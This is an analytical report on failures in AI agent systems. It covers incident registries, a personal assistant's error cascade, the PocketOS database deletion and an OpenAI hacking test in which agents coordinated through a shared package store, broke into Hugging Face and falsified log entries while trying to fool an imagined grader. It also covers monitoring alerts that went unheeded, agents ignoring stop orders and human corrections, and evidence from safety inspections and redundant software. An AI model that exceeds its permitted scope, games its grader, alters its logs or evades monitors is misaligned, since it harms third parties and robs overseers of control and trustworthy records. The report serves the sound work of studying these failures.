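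Wu divides the causes of a failure into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. One incident began in a nightly job that looked for themes across about 290 notes:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character. The program preparing a request to a language model stopped halfway, and the service rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
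2. The program wrote its error messages to the same output channel as its results. The next program therefore stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a finding from the notes.
3. A second model call, which was supposed to connect the findings, received a list of error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.
4. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

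The malformed character triggered the failure, and the shared output channel amplified it. The failure stayed hidden because no check distinguished findings from error messages and the final text read like any other digest. The most important of Wu's four repairs was a single instruction that sent error messages to a separate channel. Fixing only the malformed character would have left the system open to the next error of any kind. Wu reports that failures recurred only after repairs that addressed just the trigger.

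The incident resembles Singh and Pawar's experiment, in which a writing agent invented a story to explain a planted number, but here nobody planted anything. The same thing could happen at the claims desk if the intake agent's database search failed and the error message ended up in the "circumstances of the loss" field, where a check for empty fields would not catch it.

Wu's record also includes a failure that had a shared cause and did not spread between jobs. An automated tool added the same line of code to eight scheduled jobs but left out a second line that the first line needed, so the new safety check failed in all eight. Each job was designed to continue if the check failed, so they all ran without it.

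The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone dealt with them. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them, often because a summary looked thin or had not arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would. An insurer could similarly have someone read a few claims each week, from the customer's form to the final letter.

Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks could have prevented them. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. Wu judged that, with the checks added afterwards, the system would block at least half of a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases.

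The zero is less striking than it looks because Wu included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed green, which left out any failure that a check had caught in time. The record therefore cannot measure how many failures the checks prevented. The figure of 13 is a judgement about future repeats, made by the people who built the checks. It is still plausible that checks work better against known failures than new ones. In 12 of the 15 cases, no existing check had been designed to cover that kind of failure.

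For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty instruction and reported success because the program looked for their code in the wrong place. Wu found this only by deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which failed to react. A company with the same problem could show an auditor a long list of controls and a clean record of results. The auditor would learn much more by asking the company to trigger each control with a deliberate fault.

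The evidence covers one person's system over eight weeks. Wu and an AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper, with no independent reviewers. Wu points out that the data exclude failures nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be more than 60 days.

### What the incident registries count

Public registries cover many organisations, but they depend on what someone chose to disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of these, a system based on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm to someone.

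The 24% depends mostly on how many researchers published their findings, so it is not the chance that an agent will cause harm. In the full registry, 285 records are security weaknesses or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, and only five of these involved actual harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in real use and failures without an attacker, and 179 of these caused harm. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose from 24% to 40%.

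The registry has a category for multi-agent systems and uses OWASP's code for cascading failures. That code covers any fault that spreads across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet, so a record involving only one agent can qualify. Rules alone assigned the OWASP codes for 175 records, and most records have more than one code. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the counts to judge how common each mechanism is. The registry has no field for a shared cause, although its code for compromised components would cover some shared causes.

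The 487 records include a field for safeguards, but for 390 of them the sources do not report how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues leave the field out of their statistical analysis and note that people seldom report safeguards that work. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing something unprompted, and 87 of them caused harm. This finding helps with designing tests, because many safety tests, including those of the CASPIAN monitor, cover only attacks.

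Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They sorted failures in interactions between agents and people into 12 types, such as an agent exceeding its instructions or ignoring an order to stop. They define agents broadly, including voice assistants and companion chatbots. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved at every step.

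The study includes failures that take place entirely among agents only if they affect people. The researchers did not count cascades or shared causes. They also found that neither database records whether there was a checkpoint where a person could have intervened.

Individual cases still show how safeguards failed. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve production changes, but the agent had inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it act without the second approval. In another case, a user repeatedly messaged an agent from a phone to tell it to stop deleting emails, but had to reach a computer to end the process. By then, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

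*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) comes closest to counting failures between agents. It classifies 62 incidents from January 2023 to July 2026 into four layers: the single agent, interaction among agents, human supervision, and operations. Interaction among agents or through shared data was the primary layer in seven incidents (11%) and played some part in 17 (27%). The single agent was the primary layer in 52.

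The figure of seven is uncertain, and the figure of 17 is more so. Language models extracted the features of each incident, and fixed rules then assigned the layers. Agreement was 0.83 between two versions of the instructions given to one Claude model, but 0.643 between Claude and an OpenAI model. After an author settled the disagreements, the number of incidents rose from 50 to 62. The average overlap between the two models' lists of additional layers was 0.173, where 1 would mean identical lists. Ten of the 17 incidents depend on those additional layers, as does the paper's claim that 82% of failures involve several layers.

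The coding rules could also hide some cascades, because they assign an incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. The claims desk's cascade, for example, counts as a single-agent failure if a better intake agent would not have swapped the digits. But the interaction layer also includes problems with shared data, so some of the seven incidents may not have involved an error passing between agents.

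| Source | Several interacting agents | Cascades | Shared causes | Whether a safeguard held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 487 records | Has a category | Has a code, which also covers single agents | No field | Not stated in 390 records |
| Wang and colleagues, 695 records | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | No field for checkpoints in the source databases |
| Telukunta and colleagues, 62 records | Primary in 7, some part in 17, including shared data | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | Only failures included |

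Even with a complete set of labels, researchers would still have to decide what counts as one incident. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at the website builder Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw. This is one incident in a database, but someone studying common causes would count more than 170 correlated failures. Kumar and colleagues count a whole attack campaign as one record, so even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents could be a single record.

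### PocketOS: one agent, one token

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token for the hosting company Railway that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete production data.

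A mistake in a test environment led to the loss of the live database and then of its backups. Only one agent acted, and no other agent received a wrong output from it. The database and the backups were both exposed to the same token, so the incident is better described as a common-cause failure than as a cascade. A coder who treated the test environment and the live database as separate workflows could still apply the registry's cascade code.

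The distinction affects which remedy a company would choose. A token limited to web domains would have saved the database, as would a rule in ordinary code that held every deletion for human approval. Backups that the token could not reach would have made the loss recoverable. A better handoff format would not have helped, because there was no handoff. OWASP's advice to have an independent policy engine check an agent's plans fits this case much better than it fits the case of the swapped policy number.

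The PocketOS incident is therefore good evidence that excessive permissions are dangerous, but it provides little evidence about whether errors spread among agents. It also shows that an accurate description of a control can make it seem sound when it is not. The company could have stated truthfully that it had issued the token for a narrow purpose, even though the token allowed more than that purpose required.

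### What a failure rate would require

None of the registries records how many agents were running or for how long, so nobody can turn their counts into rates. The 81 harmful events in Kumar and colleagues' registry would be about 8 per 1,000 deployments if there were 10,000 deployments, but about 8 per 100,000 if there were a million. A yearly rise in incidents could mean that companies are using more agents, that agents are becoming less reliable, or that journalists are paying more attention.

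Unreported failures are probably numerous. Wu documented 22 incidents in one personal system over eight weeks, while Telukunta and colleagues searched more widely and found 62 that met their criteria over three and a half years. Most of Wu's incidents were too minor to make the news, so the two counts are not directly comparable. But a large company could have many similar failures without any reaching a registry.

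Researchers also miss incidents that are already public. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 database entries that their search had passed over, and 23 of them belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775 such entries, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total.

None of the three studies records whether an organisation had adopted a framework before the failure, so they cannot be used to compare compliant organisations with others. Kumar and colleagues map their records to OWASP's list, but the mapping describes how an agent failed, not whether the company followed OWASP's guidelines.

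Their data on autonomy show how a comparison can mislead without this kind of information. Among the 336 records where a generative system acted, harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that needed human approval, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence that human approval works, because 23 of the 25 records for agents that needed approval are weaknesses or demonstrations disclosed by researchers, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for type of disclosure, the figures became 41% and 45%. Even these are unreliable, because so few of the records for agents that needed approval come from real use.

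Telukunta and colleagues scored the controls of 35 publicly described deployments, but their study does not show whether deployments with better controls fail less often. All 35 scored in the lowest of five bands, so there was no well-controlled group to compare with the rest, and the researchers did not measure how often the deployments failed. They also worked from public documents and treated a control as absent if the documents did not mention it.

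Better incident reports would solve part of the problem. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue that public information is rarely enough to explain why an agent failed. They want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. An investigator could then tell whether the failure came from the system, its circumstances (such as hidden instructions on a web page) or the agent's misunderstanding of a request. They also recommend that developers and deployers keep this information, since it may be too sensitive to publish.

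Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Wang and colleagues ask for the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person last gave input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed.

Incident reports would need a few more fields for researchers to study cascades and shared causes. A report would need to list every agent involved, the model and data sources each one used, and what the agents passed to each other. It should also state which safeguards were active and what each one did. Where possible, it should include the result of a rerun with the first agent's output corrected. Companies would also have to report near misses, because a registry of only harmful events leaves out the cases where a safeguard worked.

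## Case investigations of failures across many agents

Hardly any public account of an agent failure contains all of that information. The closest is the record of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two other cases are useful comparisons. In the AI Village in 2025, models from three companies pursued the same invented fact, and in November 2026 a run of technology outages looked like a joint failure but may not have been one. The same questions apply to each case: what started it, what linked the agents or systems, which safeguards existed, what ended it, and what is still unknown.

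One case can prove that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. A monitor that missed one break-in may have stopped a few others or thousands.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to be sealed off from the others and from the internet. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

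Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct what happened, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers. In the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
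|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages that they share |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the store; staff find that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
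| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board in the rebuilt store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents with the break-in |

The trouble began with an unintended flaw in many of ExploitGym's tasks, where the weakness that the agent had to use could not yield the secret string. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

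The impossible tasks were one common cause, and the model was another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded getting around obstacles by unintended means and collaborating through improvised channels. These causes alone might only have led many agents to try to cheat separately. The package store linked the agents because they all fetched software from it, even though OpenAI had separated their working environments, and it did not hide one user's activity from another.

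Discoveries spread fast once agents could read one another's messages. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Their instructions had told them to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because it might help the group.

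A false belief also drove the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce valid answers without solving their tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they expected a grader to read their logs and disqualify any answer obtained improperly, an idea they had taken from the published ExploitGym paper. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this imagined grader, and the break-in grew out of a search for clues about how it worked.

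This looks like false consensus on a large scale. It is unclear how much the agents persuaded one another and how much each drew the same conclusion from the same paper. OpenAI's report says the models' motive was to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think learning about the grader was a stronger motive.

### Alerts that did not end the incident

OpenAI's monitoring detected trouble twice before the break-in. In June, the responders worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board, but saw no need to stop the run. In July, they took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator control. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board at the time or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face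 breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings.

The rebuild erased the old messages, but the impossible tasks remained, the agents still shared a store, and the research model had trained while an earlier board existed. Agents had a new board running the day after the tests resumed. Removing those tasks, or giving each agent its own store, would have addressed the cause more directly. On a smaller scale, failures in Wu's personal assistant also returned after repairs that dealt only with the trigger.

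Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' written reasoning concerned the automatic grader, not human reviewers. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems inconsistent with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two sets of records differ. Either way, a company should keep its logs where its agents can't alter them, since an auditor or a monitor may have no other evidence.

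OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents. Hugging Face had no power over OpenAI's agents, but it could revoke its own credentials. Reid and colleagues describe roughly this situation in open environments, where a company has to defend itself against agents that it does not govern.

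On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched.

Material the agents had left in the store remained there after they were stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Xie and colleagues' model of spreading errors also implies that blocking new messages is not enough when old ones remain available.

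OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says the instructions and software around its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Both claims come from tests that OpenAI ran itself after studying the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run in June.

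A new rule for the most serious alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It also plans to specify who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. These changes fit the argument of *The Structural Compliance Thesis* that authority has to be clear before a control can work. But the incident is weak evidence for the thesis as a whole, because separate package stores might have prevented the collaboration regardless of who was in charge.

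### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's response was adequate. The account of the missed alerts therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

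The repeat visits improved the evidence considerably. At first, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. This sample could not show what share of the agents on the board had joined the attack, because it over-represented those that had. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected for use of the board. The researchers traced 100 random messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The set still left out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, so it provides little evidence about why most agents stayed away.

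Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the two models in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers found no case of Sol lying, but say they might not have recognised one.

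They also had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun the test without the impossible tasks. The 93% figure and the agents' own reasoning are strong evidence that those tasks caused the trouble, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested this by experiment.

Critics said the team was too small and the questions too narrow. They objected to using a suspect model to examine the evidence. Some also denied that the report was independent, because OpenAI could redact non-public information and could refuse the researchers access next time.

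Wijk and colleagues had already conceded part of this in a footnote. They say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from cuts disclosed in the report. They took no payment except the computing credits. They defend their use of AI by saying that nobody could have analysed so much material in the time without it.

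The admitted pressure casts more doubt on the report's tone and emphasis than on its counts, which the researchers could check against the messages. The narrow scope is a more serious problem for readers interested in safeguards. METR itself had set a higher standard a few weeks earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the team got interviews and transcripts, but not the main model or its training data.

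A court may look further into the safeguards, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The notes in May and the alert in June support that charge. In OpenAI's favour, the agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about. These are still allegations, and they don't settle whether better safeguards would have prevented the attack.

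### The contact list in the AI Village

The AI Village's search for an invented contact list was much smaller and involved no attack. The agents wanted contacts because they were trying to bring 100 people to an event in San Francisco. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 made up 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look them up, and Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create the contact file. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the search, which lasted four days. The agents ran for two hours a day, so it took up to about eight hours of running time.

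This case involved two errors, an invention by one agent and a misunderstanding at the handoff to the next. The agents were linked by the group chat, shared files and their memories. The organisers observed that o3 invented far more than the other agents, which tended to accept what they read and save it as fact. This fits the experiments in which models gave up right answers after reading wrong ones.

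People were the main safeguard, but the agents kept searching even after people repeatedly corrected them. Some agents began producing substitutes for the list. Opus searched its mailbox and compiled a list of the agents themselves and the help desk.

A different intervention during the same project worked. The agents had spent weeks looking for a venue, partly because of a budget that o3 had also invented. On day 20, the organisers asked them to give up and choose a park, and o3 immediately picked one. Telling agents to drop a task may work better than telling them that a belief is false, though the two interventions differed in other ways and each happened only once.

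The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, but the organisers do not explain why. It is also unclear whether the empty file prolonged the search or whether o3's claim alone would have been enough to keep it going. A program that counted the entries in the file would have found none instead of 93. Rerunning the episode with that check would show whether it stops the search, but the organisers describe no such test. The harm was slight, and 23 people came to the park on 18 June.

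The problem persists with newer models. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that agents in the Village often catch such mistakes within a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it without question. Keeping a link from each claim to its source would let a later agent check it, as in the safeguard that Xie and colleagues tested.

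### The outages of November 2026

Seven well-known organisations had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations for them.

| Organisation | Date | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 November | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
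| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights for over four hours |
| United Airlines | 16 November | An outage in its own system |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | A technical issue with sign-ins |
| National Security Agency | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed security patches |

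Many people suspected a connection. The government said there was "zero" indication of a connection or an attack, and the companies said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft added that neither AI nor agents caused its outage. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but nothing in the reporting ties that breach to the outages. There is no evidence that any AI agent failed here, but the case shows how hard it is to tell a shared cause from a coincidence.

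One possible shared cause is that AI tools are finding security flaws quickly, so organisations hurry to install patches, some of which break the systems they are meant to protect. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this had happened at the NSA after an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The same alert can't explain Microsoft's defect, because Microsoft started installing its fix months earlier. Microsoft has not said what that fix was for, so another security flaw could have prompted it.

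Whether seven outages in a week is surprising depends on how common outages are. If outages of this size happened independently at an average of three a week, about 83% of years would have a calendar week with seven or more by chance. At an average of one a week, only about one year in 230 would. Nobody quoted in the coverage gives the usual rate. News attention also distorts the count, since a sign-in problem at a hotel chain might not have made national news in a quieter week.

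The official statements do not establish that the outages were unrelated. The organisations concerned issued them within days, and most of the explanations are a phrase long. On 17 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It knew by 20 July because both companies had detailed records to compare. Investigators looking for a link between the November outages would need to know which software each organisation had changed, when, and who supplied it. The Associated Press asked the companies for more information, but they had nothing to add.

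## Evidence from other industries on compliance and safeguards

Nobody appears to have compared failure rates between organisations that follow a framework for AI agents and those that don't. US workplace safety regulators have come close to a similar comparison for their own rules, because they choose some inspections by lottery. Software engineers, stock exchanges and cloud providers also have long experience with redundancy, emergency halts and automated systems that interact. How much of this applies to AI agents depends partly on whether the failures are small and frequent or rare and system-wide.

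### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is usually misleading. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries even if inspections help. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits. From 1996 to 2006, California's regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which allowed a fairer comparison.

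*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injuries cost 26% less. The published 95% confidence intervals appear to use a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for the reduction in injuries and from 8% to 40% for the reduction in costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove firms out of business.

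The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than relying on employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) noted that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor records. A study of AI agents would need a similar outside measure, such as customer complaints.

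A Department of Labor review, which has the same title as the paper, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate, so Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial is too generous. The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw and had to find similar firms for comparison. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, and the reviewers are confident that inspections caused at least part of the decline in injuries.

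A larger federal programme used a recorded lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others in the year they were chosen and the next three. This was the study's pre-planned main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within three years, which would make the effect of inspections look smaller.

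In a later paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same researchers found a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). Much of the difference between the two estimates is probably because the later paper covers a longer period and handles inspections of the comparison group differently. The researchers also estimate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

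These studies are good evidence that outside enforcement can modestly reduce ordinary accidents. But a safety inspector looks at actual working conditions, applies detailed rules and can impose fines, whereas an auditor who certifies a company's AI management system mostly examines its processes. A closer equivalent for the claims desk would be an inspector who submits a claim with a swapped policy number and checks whether the payment goes out. If a regulator chose companies for such tests by lottery and recorded every company in the draw, researchers could measure the tests' effect much as they did for injuries.

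### Do certified companies have fewer accidents?

Certification is harder to evaluate because companies choose it. Levine gives an example based on a voluntary federal safety programme that admits only firms with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have better safety records than their industry and than they had before, although the programme achieved nothing. A certificate for AI agents would appear to work for the same reason if certifiers turned away companies with recent incidents.

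The best evidence on certification concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required companies to have certain processes and did not set a maximum accident rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%.

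This design controls for stable differences between workplaces, but some companies may have sought a certificate while improving safety for other reasons, such as having just hired a better safety manager. The true effect may therefore be below 20%.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found a much weaker relationship among 5,147 Spanish companies, 1,898 of them certified.

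| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Of these three differences, only the one for fatal accidents was statistically significant, with certified companies having the higher rate. This does not show that certification causes deaths. The figures appear to average each company's own rate, in which case a single death at a certified company with two employees would add 0.26 to the certified figure. Adding industry and company size to the statistical model for deaths also made it non-significant. With the same adjustments, certified companies had slightly fewer minor accidents, but the model explained less than 5% of the variation between companies.

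In Spain, certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, which seems to contradict the American finding that safer workplaces seek them. Both findings could be true if dangerous industries certify more often and the safer workplaces within each industry are the ones that apply. The Spanish survey has no measurements from before certification, so the American study is better evidence on cause and effect.

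Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many companies adopted the standard mainly for their image and changed little in practice. That is a reasonable explanation for a weak relationship, but they did not measure what the companies did.

### Security on paper and in practice

Information security is closer to AI agents, but the evidence about its main certificate, ISO/IEC 27001, is poorer. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen report in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that research has mostly covered why companies adopt the standard, what stops them, and how the stock market reacts. The stock market results conflict. A study of 32 American companies found no significant reaction to certification, while a study of 111 announcements found a positive one. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may have little to do with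 how many breaches the certificate prevents.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied security spending using data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguish substantive adopters, which build security into their daily routines, from symbolic adopters, which buy it largely for appearances. Over time, security investments reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters.

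This seems to support *The Structural Compliance Thesis*, but the researchers never observed how the hospitals used their security tools. They used a statistical model to divide hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time, with characteristics such as size, age and ownership as predictors. They interpreted one group as symbolic adopters. Because breaches helped define the groups, the result can't independently confirm that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The smaller hospitals in that group may also have lacked money or skilled staff.

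An insurer's regulator could avoid this problem by first measuring adoption, for example by counting how many planted errors reviewers catch, and only then counting wrong payments.

### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

The inspection and certification studies count injuries at individual workplaces, most of which are common enough that a study of a few hundred or a few thousand firms can detect a difference. These studies are weak evidence about disasters that affect a whole system at once. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters, although preventing explosions takes different measures from preventing falls.

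A similar gap could arise at the claims desk. Suppose it makes 1,000 small errors a year at $500 each, and once in 20 years a misreading shared by all its agents costs $20 million. The small errors cost $500,000 a year, and the shared misreading costs an average of $1 million a year. A compliance programme that cuts only the small errors by 9% would save $45,000 a year, or 3% of the expected annual loss of $1.5 million. But in most years only the small errors would occur, so the insurer's losses would appear to have fallen by 9%.

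Waiting to see whether the rare failure happens takes too long. To be 95% confident that such failures occur less than once in 20 years, the insurer would need about 60 years without one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rate of systems that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. A target of one failure per billion hours would require about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Running many copies of an agent in parallel would accumulate hours faster, but the copies share a model, so a thousand copies that have never failed could all have the same undiscovered weakness.

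### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped to reach very low software failure rates through redundancy. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification and a vote decides the output. The method depends on the programs having different faults. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival of interest because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

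Knight and Leveson tested that condition in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more and compared every answer with that of a carefully tested 28th program.

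Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed together. If programs with the same average failure rate of 0.0007 failed independently, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would be less than one in a trillion.

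The result upset supporters of the method, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students, that the acceptance test was too short, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

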